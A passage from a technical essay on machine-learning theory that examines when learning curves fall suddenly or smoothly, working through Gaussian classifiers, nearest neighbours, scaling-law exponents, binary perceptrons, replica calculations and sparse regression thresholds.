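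Suppose a noiseless linear rule has 100 equally important inputs but the learner sees only 90 of them. In the theorem of Belkin and his co-authors, the weights of the missing inputs raise the error in the same way as noise. The average error at 100 examples is then 1.1 instead of zero, which is worse than with no training, and it can never fall below 0.1. Xu and his co-authors find the same effect with waves. When the model omits some of the frequencies, the error diverges where n equals the number of frequencies it includes, even without noise. A small mismatch in the form of the rule is enough to replace the cliff with a peak, which fits the thesis well.

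Unnecessary unknowns do less harm. If the learner is given 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant inputs, its error is still 50% at 100 examples and reaches zero at 200. The threshold depends on the number of unknowns in the method, even if the true rule has fewer. We could check this with the band-limited network by letting the penalty allow frequencies up to 3 while the function still stops at 2. The cliff should then move from 25 examples to 49.

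Viering and Loog's classification task goes against the thesis. It has the sharpest fall of all, even though the prior is a terrible match, because a minimum-norm fit favours small weights and the true rule has a weight of 100. Giving the useful input its natural size improves the match but replaces the sudden drop with a gradual decline. This happens because "prior" covers both the method's linear form and its preference for small weights. The error can reach zero because the linear form includes the true rule, but it stays high until just before then because that rule needs a large weight.

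A perfect match leaves nothing to learn, so there can't be a cliff either. Viering and Loog describe a learner that estimates the bias of a coin and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. If the coin is fair, its first prediction of 50% is already the best possible. One toss moves the prediction to one third or two thirds, and the average loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75 before slowly falling back.

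A closer match between the method and the true rule therefore doesn't always produce a sharper cliff. In these models, the error collapses if the method's form includes the true rule and has few enough unknowns for the data to determine. The collapse is most sudden when the method's bias within that form doesn't help it find the true rule. Wang and colleagues also offer no way to measure the match separately from the learning curve, so their thesis is easier to apply after seeing a cliff than before.

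Counting unknowns is less useful when a task doesn't require determining all of them. In another of Wang and colleagues' models, the inputs of two classes are normally distributed around opposite centres, and the learner averages the examples to find the direction between the centres. With 100 inputs and centres three standard deviations from the midpoint, their formula gives an error rate of 19% after one example, 1.7% after 11 and 0.2% after 100. A rough estimate of the direction classifies most points correctly, so nearly all of the fall in error comes long before there are as many examples as weights. Hastie and his co-authors describe a similar effect when thousands of inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. As the number of inputs grows, ridge regression on them behaves increasingly like ridge regression on the hidden variables, and the relevant count is then closer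 to the number of hidden variables than to the number of inputs.

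## How dimension moves and stretches the fall

"High dimension smooths the cliff" can mean four different things: the fall comes later, it is spread over more examples, repeated runs agree more closely, or the curve is less steep on a log-log plot. The two-class model of Wang and colleagues is useful for separating these claims because its learning curve has a simple formula in which the dimension appears only once.

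### The two-class Gaussian model

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made up of d numbers. The two classes have centres on one axis, at a distance s on either side of the origin. Each of the d numbers has independent normal noise with variance 1. The direction of the axis doesn't matter, because the noise is the same in every direction. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, which flips the negative class onto the positive one, and averages the results to get its weights w. It classifies a new input x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x.

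Take any particular w. On a new example, y(w·x) has a normal distribution with mean s·w₁ and variance ‖w‖², where w₁ is the weight along the true axis. The classifier is wrong when this number is negative, so

test error = Φ(−s·w₁/‖w‖)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The ratio w₁/‖w‖ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one. The error therefore depends only on s and on that angle.

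Averaging n examples gives a weight of about s along the true axis, plus noise with variance 1/n in each of the d directions. The noise in any single direction is small, but the squares add up to about d/n, so ‖w‖² is about s² + d/n. Substituting this gives

test error ≈ Φ(−s/√(1 + d/(ns²)))

Wang and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000 simulated training sets for each of several values of d and s. It was extremely accurate for large d and still close to the median error for small d. (Their printed definition of Φ is missing a factor of ½ in the exponent, but their results use the correct function.)

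For large n the formula becomes

test error ≈ Φ(−s) + c·d/n, with c = e^(−s²/2)/(s√(8π))

The first term is the irreducible error. The classes overlap, so even the true direction misclassifies some points. The second term is a power law with exponent 1.

The table gives the error for two strengths of signal. The second and third columns translate examples per dimension into training-set sizes.

| Examples per dimension | n if d = 10,000 | n if d = 100 | Error, s = 3 | Error, s = 5 |
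|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | – | 46% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 10 | – | 39% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.9% | 0.0012% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.22% | 0.00005% |
| No limit | – | – | 0.135% | 0.00003% |

### What a larger dimension changes

The formula contains n and d only through their ratio, so a task with 100 times as many inputs needs 100 times as many examples to reach the same error. On a logarithmic axis, the whole curve moves two decades to the right and keeps its shape. (In some other models a larger dimension also makes the fall narrower.)

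The move can make it possible to measure a plateau that exists only in theory at a lower dimension. With 100 inputs and s = 3, the first example already brings the error down to 19%. Errors of 46% and 39% would need a hundredth and a tenth of an example, so they can't be measured. With 10,000 inputs, they are the errors after one example and after ten, and the curve has a visible slow start. In this respect, a higher dimension makes the curve look more like a cliff.

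When the error is plotted against n on a linear axis, the fall stretches in proportion to d. Cutting the error from 19% to 1.9% takes nine more examples with 100 inputs, 900 with 10,000 and 90,000 with a million. Someone who collects data in batches of 100 would see the error collapse after the first batch with 100 inputs but decline over many batches with 10,000, although the two curves are identical when plotted against n/d.

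Higher dimension also makes the runs more alike. The squared length of the noise in the learned weights is a sum of about d independent terms, and its relative spread across training sets is √(2/d), which is 14% for d = 100 and 1.4% for d = 10,000. The learned weights also vary by chance along the true axis, and at a fixed n/d this variation shrinks at the same rate. With s = 3 and n/d = 0.01, a training set one standard deviation better or worse than average along that axis gives an error of 13% or 28% when d = 100, but about 19% or 20% when d = 10,000. A single run therefore traces a smoother curve in high dimension, though the typical curve has the same shape as before.

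The signal s controls how steep the fall is. With s = 5, going from 0.01 to 0.1 examples per dimension cuts the error from 1.3% to 0.0012%, so ten times the data reduces the error about a thousandfold. With s = 3, the same step reduces it only tenfold. The highest local exponent is about 1.3 for s = 3 and 3.3 for s = 5, and for large s it is roughly s²/8, whatever the dimension. The curve is steepest near n = d/s², where the learned direction is about 45° away from the true one.

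A stronger signal also makes the error fall at a smaller n. The error is halfway down, at 25%, when n is roughly d/(2s⁴), so doubling s reduces this threshold about sixteenfold, while doubling d only doubles it. A forecaster who knows the number of inputs but has a poor estimate of the signal can therefore be wrong about the threshold by a large factor.

Few experiments could measure the steepest part of these curves. An error of 0.0012% is one mistake in about 84,000 test examples, so a test set of 10,000 would probably show no mistakes at all. Accuracy, which is what most people look at, changes gradually. For s = 3 the width is about 240. With 10,000 inputs, accuracy rises from 55% to 95% between about two training examples and about 470. A stronger signal narrows this range only slightly, to a width of about 190 for s = 5 and toward 171 as s grows. The linear rule's fall is much narrower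 on this measure, with a width of 9. Whether the Gaussian model's cliff matters depends on whether a user cares about raising accuracy from 55% to 95% or about reducing mistakes from one in 80 to one in 84,000.

### Extra inputs can also help

This model assumes that each added input brings another unit of noise variance and no signal. For example, in the task with 10,000 inputs and s = 3, adding 30,000 pure-noise inputs raises the error after 100 examples from 19% to 33%. The opposite assumption reverses the conclusion.

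If the total noise stays constant as the number of inputs increases to 40,000, each input has a quarter of its former variance. The centres are now twice as far apart relative to the noise in any one direction, so s is effectively 6. The error after 100 examples drops to 4.2% instead of rising, and the halfway point moves from 59 examples to 14. The steepest point stays near d/s², which is about 1,100 examples in both cases. The irreducible error falls from 0.135% to about one in a billion. The learned direction approaches the true one at exactly the same rate, but the same error in direction now causes fewer misclassifications.

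The same thing happens if each new input is as informative as the old ones, because s² then grows in proportion to d. The effect of extra inputs depends on whether they add noise or information, not only on their number.

This explains an apparent contradiction with research on few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples). Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) conclude in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* that high dimension is an advantage. They took an image network already trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object and gave it pairs of unfamiliar ones, such as coatis and numbats. They averaged the network's internal responses to each new category's training images to form a prototype, then assigned each test image to the nearer prototype. On average, this classified 92.0% of test images correctly with one training image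 per category and 98.6% with five. The same method got only about 50 to 65% right when applied to the raw pixels or to an untrained network.

Their theory measures the distance between two categories relative to the total spread within one of them, which amounts to holding the total noise constant. One noise term is then proportional to 1/(D·m), where m is the number of examples per category and D is the effective number of directions in which a category's examples vary. D equals the actual number of directions if the spread is the same in all of them, and is smaller if a few dominate. Doubling D therefore halves this term, just as doubling m does. For two categories with equal noise in many directions, their formula matches that of Wang and colleagues except for a constant factor in the noise term.

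Sorscher and colleagues give an intuitive reason. In low dimension, the distances from a test image to the training images differ a lot by chance. In high dimension, they are all close to a typical value, so chance affects the comparison less. When Sorscher and colleagues simulated categories and spread the same variation over more dimensions, the error fell as the theory predicted.

In real networks and brains, dimension is only part of the explanation, because other properties change along with it. Sorscher and colleagues found that the dimension of categories grew dramatically in the early layers of trained networks and shrank in the last ones, where the improvement came from the distance between categories instead. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports that dimension accounted for the differences in accuracy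 across most network layers, but that the distance between category centres accounted for them across human visual cortex. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) notes that a higher dimension also has a drawback, because it reduces the number of categories that a linear classifier can separate at once.

### Nearest neighbours and a curve that really flattens

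In the Gaussian model, dimension moves the curve without changing its slope, but for a nearest-neighbour method it changes the slope too, because the error depends on the distance to the nearest training example.

If n examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each occupies a small cube of volume about 1/n, with sides of about n^(−1/d). The distance to the nearest example therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d), and halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the true answer changes smoothly, copying the nearest example's answer gives an error proportional to the distance, so the squared error falls as n^(−2/d).

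Halving the squared error takes 5.7 times as much data in five dimensions and 1,024 times as much in 20. The widths of the two power laws are 243 and about 3.5 billion. The five-dimensional width happens to be close to that of the Gaussian model with s = 3, but the Gaussian model's width would still be about 240 with a million inputs.

Least squares avoids this flattening on a noiseless linear rule because each example constrains its predictions everywhere. With a nearest-neighbour method, each example affects predictions only in the region around it, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. The flattening in this case therefore comes from the method, and a forecaster can't infer it from the number of inputs.

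### Exponents and the dimension of data

Trained neural networks usually have power-law learning curves, so they too may be filling a space region by region. If photographs behaved like random points in a space with one dimension per pixel, the exponent would be almost zero and more data would barely reduce the error. But photographs of a turning head vary in only a few ways, however many pixels they contain. Researchers call the surface on which such data lie a data manifold, and the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it the intrinsic dimension.

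Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that this number determines the exponent. Their argument starts with model size. A model with N adjustable numbers can divide a d-dimensional cube into about N smaller cubes with sides of N^(−1/d) and give one constant answer in each. Its squared error falls as N^(−2/d), as in the nearest-neighbour case. Many neural networks instead compute functions made of flat, sloping pieces. If the target function is smooth, the error of a well-fitted piece is proportional to the square of the cube's side, so the squared error falls with the fourth power of the side and the exponent becomes 4/d.

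In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues made the corresponding argument for training data. If the model is large enough to fit all its training examples, the distance from a test point to the nearest example replaces the cube's side length, and the exponent in n is again 4/d for a network whose function is made of linear pieces. The table shows how much data is needed at each exponent.

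| Dimension | Data needed to halve the error, exponent 2/d | Data needed to halve the error, exponent 4/d |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 40 | About a million times | 1,024 times |

Bahri and colleagues distinguish this from a second regime, in which the data far outnumber the model's parameters and the remaining error comes from the random choice of training examples. The exponent there is 1 in every dimension. At large n, the Gaussian model belongs to this second regime, so d affects the coefficient of the power law but not the exponent. Doubling d therefore doubles the amount of data needed to reach a given error, whereas in the first regime it squares the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error.

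The theory also predicts how far a power law should extend. Doubling the resolution in every direction takes 2^d times as many parameters, so Sharma and Kaplan expected the range of model sizes with smooth scaling to grow exponentially with d, and they approximately confirmed this in simulations. According to the theory, error on a high-dimensional dataset falls more slowly, but it keeps falling smoothly over a wider range of model sizes.

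### How well the theory holds up

The cleanest tests use a teacher, which is a network with random weights that labels the data, and a student network trained to imitate it. The experimenter controls the dimension d by choosing how many inputs the teacher has. Sharma and Kaplan found that the model-size exponents agreed well with 4/d. Bahri and colleagues found the same for training data, but called the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. The exponent there hardly changed when they merged one dataset's 100 categories into broader groups, but it changed a lot when they added noise to the images. This is consistent with the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

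Another test comes from particle physics, where networks learn to approximate the formulas for collisions. The number of independent quantities in a collision is known in advance, so there is no need to estimate the dimension. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that the error fell at least as fast as the dimension-based exponent predicted.

The theory also gives only a lower bound. If the true function is a sum of simpler parts, each depending on only a few of the coordinates, a network can learn the parts separately. Sharma and Kaplan showed that the exponent then depends on the largest part, not the total dimension. In the extreme case, the inputs to a linear rule with 100 variables lie on a 100-dimensional manifold, but least squares still learns the rule exactly from 100 examples. An estimate of the intrinsic dimension therefore can't rule out a cliff. It indicates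 how slowly the error might fall if the learner finds no useful structure.

For real data, the dimension has to be measured first. Sharma and Kaplan compared each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In one dimension the second is often several times as far away, while in high dimension the two distances are almost equal. The share of points for which the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds μ is μ^(−d), where d is the dimension, so d can be estimated from how quickly this share declines as μ grows. They applied the method to the activity in trained networks, because the manifold that matters is the one the network uses for its task.

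The method can produce an estimate of intrinsic dimension even where that dimension is undefined. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines addition in modular arithmetic, where the exact solution is a symmetrical set of points and not a continuous surface, so it has no defined intrinsic dimension. With a slight perturbation, the method still gives a plausible number.

Language is the hardest case. Sharma and Kaplan used a published model-size exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53 if the exponent is exactly 4/d. Their direct measurement gave at least 90, so 53 is consistent as a lower bound but would have been a poor forecast. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d instead, and estimates a dimension of about 26 from the same exponent and about 5.7 from the later Chinchilla models, which balanced model size and data better. It attributes the larger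 figure to undertrained models. If a change in training practice can reduce the inferred dimension of language almost fivefold, the estimates must depend on more than the text.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, nevertheless defend 4/d as an explanation for language models. They put the observed exponents at 0.05 to 0.10, and the formula gives an exponent below 0.1 for any dataset with more than 40 intrinsic dimensions. They add that the formula assumes a smooth function and that a rougher one would have a smaller exponent. If the function were as rough as the velocity in a turbulent fluid, the exponent would be a third as large.

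But they also show that ignoring the irreducible error can make a true exponent of 1/3 look like 0.05 to 0.1 at large sizes. If that is where the small exponents come from, a high dimension isn't needed to explain them, and a true exponent of 1/3 would imply a dimension of only 12.

Two recent theories explain the exponent for language without a manifold. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the weak correlation between words far apart in a text. If the correlation between words k places apart falls as k^(−β), a model needs more data to detect it at longer distances, because the sampling noise in n words of text shrinks only as 1/√n. The longest usable distance therefore grows as n^(1/(2β)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls as k^(−γ) with context length k, the data exponent is γ/(2β).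 The researchers measured β and γ on a collection of children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Their predictions, which had no adjustable constants, matched the learning curves of models they trained from scratch.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent is about 1/3 for almost any text. They trace it to softmax, the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities, which slows progress as predictions become confident. Their argument concerns training time, but large models usually see each piece of text only once, so the amount of data grows with the number of training steps. They cite data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 from two analyses of the Chinchilla models. They report that Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 to 0.19, and suggest that this prediction may apply to an earlier stage of training.

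Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, the structure of the data mainly affects the coefficient of the power law. More complicated text would then move a language model's learning curve to the right, as extra noise inputs do in the Gaussian model, without making it flatter.

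## When higher dimension makes the fall sharper

In the Gaussian model, a larger dimension moves the learning curve without changing its shape. On some other tasks, the fall also becomes narrower relative to its threshold, and in the limit of infinite dimension it becomes a jump. The standard example is the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, where a counting argument shows roughly when the jump must occur.

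### Counting the students that still fit

Suppose a hidden perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs yes or no, and the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. A student is any perceptron of the same kind, and the learner may pick any student that matches the teacher on all n training examples. Each perceptron has d weights of ±1, so there are 2^d students. Haussler and colleagues group them by test error and ask how quickly the training examples rule out each group.

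A student that differs from the teacher in j of its d weights points in a direction at an angle θ to the teacher's, where cos θ = 1 − 2j/d. The two disagree on a share θ/π of all inputs, so the student's test error is ε = θ/π. The number of such students is the number of ways to choose j weights out of d. For large d this is about exp(d·S(ε)), where

S(ε) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with p = j/d = sin²(πε/2)

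Physicists call S the entropy. Each random example exposes the student with probability ε, so the student still fits after n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. The average number of remaining students with error ε is therefore about

exp(d·[S(ε) + (n/d)·ln(1 − ε)])

As d grows, this number grows exponentially if the bracket is positive and shrinks to zero if it is negative. The sign changes at n/d = S(ε)/(−ln(1 − ε)), which the table gives for several values of ε.

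| Student's test error | Examples per weight at which such students disappear |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 1.09 |
| 25% | 1.448 |
| 40% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The ratio has its maximum of 1.448 at an error of about 25%. Beyond 1.448 examples per weight, the average number of wrong students goes to zero at every error level, and only the teacher is left. The chance that any wrong student remains can't exceed the average number that remain, so this is a theorem. (The earlier proof in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* needed 2.08 examples per weight.)

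The students closest to the teacher disappear first because, although they make few mistakes, there are very few of them. With 10,000 weights, only 10,000 students have exactly one wrong weight, and each errs on 0.64% of inputs. After 5,000 examples, each still fits with a probability of about one in 70 trillion, while a huge number of students with 25% error remain. The error can't shrink gradually because the students with low error are already gone, so it has to fall from a high value straight to zero.

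The count also works for a finite number of weights. With 100 weights and 160 examples, summing over all the groups gives at most about a 3% chance that any wrong student still fits. Standard worst-case bounds require far more examples. Haussler and colleagues show that a bound based only on the total number of students guarantees perfect learning after on the order of d^(3/2) examples, where d is the number of weights. For 10,000 weights, that is about a million examples, compared with about 14,500 for the grouped count.

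### Why continuous weights give a smooth curve

If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many students, so we measure their volume instead of counting them. The share of directions at an angle πε to the teacher's is about sin(πε)^d, so the entropy becomes S(ε) = ln sin(πε). It falls towards minus infinity as ε approaches zero, because students very close to the teacher fill almost no volume.

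A student drawn at random from those that fit will most likely have the error at which S(ε) + (n/d)·ln(1 − ε) is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(1 − ε)/tan(πε) = n/d

The left side falls steadily from infinity at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 1/2, so the equation has exactly one solution for every value of n/d, and that solution changes smoothly as n grows. The error is about 35% with one example per weight, 27% with two and 9% with ten. This shortcut somewhat overstates the error, but the full calculation gives an equally smooth decline.

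With weights of ±1, the teacher is one of a discrete set of possible students, and it fits every example. As examples accumulate, they rule out the wrong students until only the teacher is left. With continuous weights, there are always students slightly closer to the teacher, so the learner can approach it gradually.

### The true threshold and the replica method

The value 1.448 is only an upper limit on the threshold. The average number of wrong students can be large because a few unlucky training sets leave an enormous number of them, even if nearly all training sets leave none. With 1,000 weights and 1,350 examples, the formula gives an average of about ten trillion wrong students. But the full calculation puts this case well past the threshold, so a typical training set of that size should leave only the teacher.

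Physicists deal with this by averaging the logarithm of the number of remaining students, Z, since rare large values have much less influence on a logarithm. To compute that average they use the replica method, which starts from the identity

ln Z = the limit of (Z^r − 1)/r as r goes to zero

For a whole number r, Z^r counts the groups of r students (the replicas) that all fit the data, and its average is relatively easy to calculate. Physicists then extend the resulting formula from whole numbers down to r = 0. Haussler and colleagues object that this exchanges two limits without rigorous justification.

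For the ±1 perceptron, the replica method predicts that the error jumps to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with this. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) later proved the replica formula for a broad class of models with random inputs, including this one, so the jump is now a theorem in the limit of infinite d. The paper puts the jump at 1.249, though *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) still quotes the older figure.

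The proof matters because an upper bound alone doesn't show the shape of the error curve. Haussler and colleagues warn that their upper bound can drop suddenly without the actual error doing so. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, also point out that classical learning theory supplies smooth upper bounds, but an error curve below a smooth bound can still have jumps.

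### Algorithms that stay stuck

Past 1.25 examples per weight, the data determine the teacher, but finding it by checking all 2^d students is impossible beyond a few dozen weights. A much faster method is approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate of every weight and repeatedly corrects each one using the others. On this task it stays at a poor solution until about 1.49 examples per weight, so its test error remains high between the two thresholds and falls at the second.

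Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, describes a simpler version in which the reason for the delay is easy to see. The learner changes its ±1 weights at random, with a preference for changes that reduce its training error. A temperature T sets how weak that preference is. When T is very high, only the number of examples per weight divided by T matters. Call it a. The learner then settles where

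a·ε − S(ε)

is smallest, with S the same entropy as before. The teacher has a value of exactly zero. For small a, there is a lower value at a high error, because so many bad students exist. At a = 1.69 the teacher becomes the best state, but the bad state remains a local minimum until a = 2.08. From the formula, its error is about 30% at 1.69 and still about 19% at 2.08.

A learner in the bad state has to pass through worse states to reach the teacher. In a high dimension it practically never gets through them, so it needs about 23% more data than the best state requires, at which point its error drops from 19% to zero. In a low dimension this barrier is smaller and a long enough run can cross it, so the measured threshold also depends on the training time.

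### Why a finite dimension rounds off the jump

In a finite dimension, the average error falls steeply instead of jumping, because some training sets determine the rule earlier than others. Another task studied by Haussler and colleagues shows exactly how steep the fall is. Each example consists of d inputs, and each input is on or off with equal probability. The learner assumes that the answer is yes only if every input on some hidden list is on. In fact, the list is empty and the answer is always yes. Suppose the learner starts with all d inputs on its list and removes any input that is off in a training example. An input stays on the list for n examples with probability 2^(−n). If j inputs are left, the learner wrongly answers no with probability 1 − 2^(−j). Averaging over j gives

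average error = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n−1))^d

With 1,000 inputs, the error is practically 100% after five examples, 86% after eight, 39% after ten, 11% after 12 and 1.5% after 15. The theoretical threshold for d inputs is log₂ d examples, which is about ten here.

Going from 90% to 10% error takes about 4.5 additional examples whether there are a thousand inputs or a trillion. But the threshold rises from 10 examples with a thousand inputs to 20 with a million and 40 with a trillion, so the ratio of the training-set size at 10% error to the size at 90% error shrinks from 1.57 to 1.25 to 1.12. This ratio approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, but the fall takes no fewer examples. It looks sharper because the plateau before it is longer.

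The same class of rules can also produce a slow curve. If the true answer is always no, the bound that Haussler and colleagues derive for the test error of any student that fits the training data declines roughly as (ln s)/s, where s = n/log₂ d. Whether the error falls suddenly can depend on the rule as well as on the learner and the dimension. It doesn't depend on the rule for the ±1 perceptron, because every teacher gives the same learning curve.

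When the threshold is proportional to d, the fall often spans on the order of √d examples. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved a result of this kind in *Living on the edge* for noiseless linear rules with normally distributed inputs. Their learner chooses the weights that minimise a convex penalty among those that fit the data exactly. When most of the true weights are zero, the usual penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and the learner can then find the rule with fewer than d examples.

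The threshold is a number δ, which Amelunxen and colleagues call the statistical dimension. It depends on both the penalty and the true weights. For any small probability η, they prove that

- the chance of finding the exact rule is at most η if n ≤ δ − a√d
- the chance is at least 1 − η if n ≥ δ + a√d

where a = √(8 ln(4/η)), or about 6.9 for η = 1%. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, δ is about 0.33d for the absolute-value penalty. The table shows what the theorem then guarantees.

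| Weights | Success at most 1% up to | Success at least 99% from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,600 examples | 3,980 examples | 1.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 322,000 examples | 336,000 examples | 1.04 |

With a million weights, the range between near-certain failure and near-certain success covers ten times as many examples as with 10,000 weights, but it is far narrower in proportion to the number of examples needed. Higher dimension therefore makes the fall here look more gradual on a linear axis of training examples and sharper on a logarithmic one.

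For 100 weights the theorem is too loose to be useful, since it allows a margin of 69 examples on either side of the threshold. But Amelunxen and colleagues simulated many combinations of sparsity and training-set size with 100 weights, and the sizes at which half the trials succeeded matched the predicted threshold almost perfectly.

These results concern the probability of finding the exact rule, which can change much more abruptly than the test error. For ordinary least squares on a noiseless linear rule with 100 weights, that probability jumps from zero at 99 examples to one at 100, even though the average error falls linearly from the first example. A sudden jump in this probability is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a plateau in the error.

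Viering and Loog warn that real transitions will be more gradual, a point they credit to Haim Sompolinsky and Manfred Opper, two of the physicists who developed the theory. Finite dimension is one reason to expect this. Real data also violate the assumptions behind the calculations, which usually include independent inputs, noise of a known form or none, and a student of exactly the same form as the teacher.

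### All or nothing in sparse regression

The sharpest of these theorems concerns a linear rule in which very few inputs matter. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, consider d normally distributed inputs, of which k have a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The outputs contain noise with standard deviation σ. The learner knows k and σ but not which inputs matter. The critical training-set size is

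n* = 2k·ln(d/k)/ln(1 + k/σ²)

For a million inputs, 100 of them relevant, and σ = 1, this is 2 × 100 × 9.21/4.62, or about 400 examples. Ordinary least squares, which doesn't use the fact that most weights are zero, would need about a million.

Let M be the expected squared distance between the learned and the true weights, which equals the test error minus the irreducible error σ². With no data, the best guess gives every weight the value k/d, and M is about k. According to the theorem, in the limit of large d, no method can lower M by any fixed fraction with slightly fewer than n* examples, but with slightly more, M becomes a vanishing fraction of k. For a linear rule with arbitrary weights, every example instead reduces the error by the same amount.

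n* is the information needed to identify the relevant inputs divided by the most information one example can supply. There are roughly exp(k·ln(d/k)) ways to choose those inputs, so identifying the right choice takes about k·ln(d/k) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). One example supplies at most ½·ln(1 + M/σ²) nats, which is largest when the learner knows nothing and M = k.

Reeves and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search succeeds just above n*. The total can be large enough by then only if nearly every earlier example supplied the maximum, which is possible only if M stayed at k the whole time. If the learner had identified half of the relevant inputs well before n*, M would have shrunk, each later example would have supplied less than the maximum, and the total would still have been too small at n*.

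The theorem requires k/σ² to exceed a large constant, so the noise must be weak compared with the signal. For the flat part of the curve, k must also be well below √d, at most d^(1/2−c) for some fixed c > 0. The example meets this second condition because k = 100 is the cube root of d = 1,000,000.

But the estimate of 400 examples comes from a formula for infinite d, and the theorem's explicit guarantees are much weaker at this size. They begin at about 920 examples, where the chance that the squared distance, which starts at 100, still exceeds 22 could be as high as 14%. The explicit version of the flat part applies only if d/k is above about 10^165. So the theorem doesn't show that a real curve with a million inputs stays flat up to 400 examples. The 400 is also approximate, because the information argument gives about 440 when it uses the exact number of combinations.

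The jump is also less complete if k is a fixed share of d. Reeves and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in that case, with a strong enough signal, the error falls partly before the jump and is still above zero after it. The all-or-nothing curve appears as that share goes to zero.

Extra inputs barely delay the threshold, because only the logarithm of d appears in the formula. Increasing the number of inputs from a million to a trillion raises n* from about 400 to about 1,000. In the Gaussian model, the same increase would require a million times as much data. Removing the noise has an even more dramatic effect. With σ = 0, one example is enough in principle, because different sets of random real numbers almost never have exactly the same sum. (The learner would need to see the output to hundreds of decimal places.)

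Here too, the known fast methods need many more examples than are needed in principle to identify the inputs. An exhaustive search would have to check about 10^442 sets of 100 inputs. The lasso, a fast method that adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to least squares, reliably finds the exact inputs once n is at least 2k·ln(d − k). That is about 2,760 examples, or seven times n*. Reeves and colleagues describe finding a fast method that works near n* as largely an open problem. Fast methods exist for a related problem in communications, where the designer of a code can arrange the nonzero weights in blocks and choose the size of each weight.

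### A jump with continuous weights

The ±1 perceptron and sparse regression both have a finite list of possible rules, but a jump doesn't require one. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*. They study a perceptron with continuous weights whose answer alternates between yes and no as the weighted sum of its inputs grows. If h is that sum, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the answer is yes when sin(f·h) is positive and no when it is negative, so the frequency f sets how often the answer changes. They present the model as a quantum circuit, but an ordinary computer can simulate it, and the jump comes entirely from the periodic output.

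An ordinary perceptron divides the input space into two halves, so a student that points even roughly in the teacher's direction gets most answers right. The periodic perceptron divides it into parallel stripes with alternating answers, each about one standard deviation wide at f = 3. A student whose direction is only slightly correct still puts most inputs in nearly random stripes, so its answers are little better than guesses until its direction is nearly right.

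At this frequency, the predicted error drops abruptly from 0.49999 to 0.1915 at 3.21 examples per weight. The cosine of the angle between student and teacher jumps from 0.006 (almost a right angle) to 0.968 (about 14 degrees). Before the jump, the error is so close to guessing that a forecaster has almost nothing to measure. The jump occurs only for frequencies above about 1.944. Below that, the error falls smoothly, as it does for the ordinary perceptron.

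After the jump, the error is still above zero and falls as a power law. For large n it is about 0.625·d/n at every frequency, the same as for the ordinary perceptron with continuous weights. Someone who saw only this part of the curve would have no reason to suspect an earlier plateau and jump.

These numbers are predictions of the replica method, and nobody has proved them yet. Benatti and colleagues also assume replica symmetry, meaning that any two students drawn at random from those that fit are equally similar. Their formula matches the one that Barbier and colleagues proved, but they note that the proof covers normally distributed inputs and more regular output functions. They use ±1 inputs and an output that switches abruptly, and they list a proof for that case as an open problem.

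Raising the frequency f only slightly increases the amount of data the task needs in principle. To answer correctly, the student must locate the teacher's direction to within about one stripe. This takes roughly ln f nats per weight, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most ln 2. The predicted threshold rises from 3.2 examples per weight at f = 3 to about 4.4 at f = 5.

For message passing, the effect of frequency is enormous. If it starts with no information about the teacher, it stays close to guessing until about

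n/d = 0.409·e^(f²)/f⁴

The formula, an approximation for high frequencies, gives roughly 40 examples per weight at f = 3 and 47 million at f = 5. With 1,000 weights and f = 5, 4,400 examples would be enough to determine the rule approximately, but message passing would show no progress with fewer than about 47 billion.

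## How many separate thresholds add up to a smooth curve

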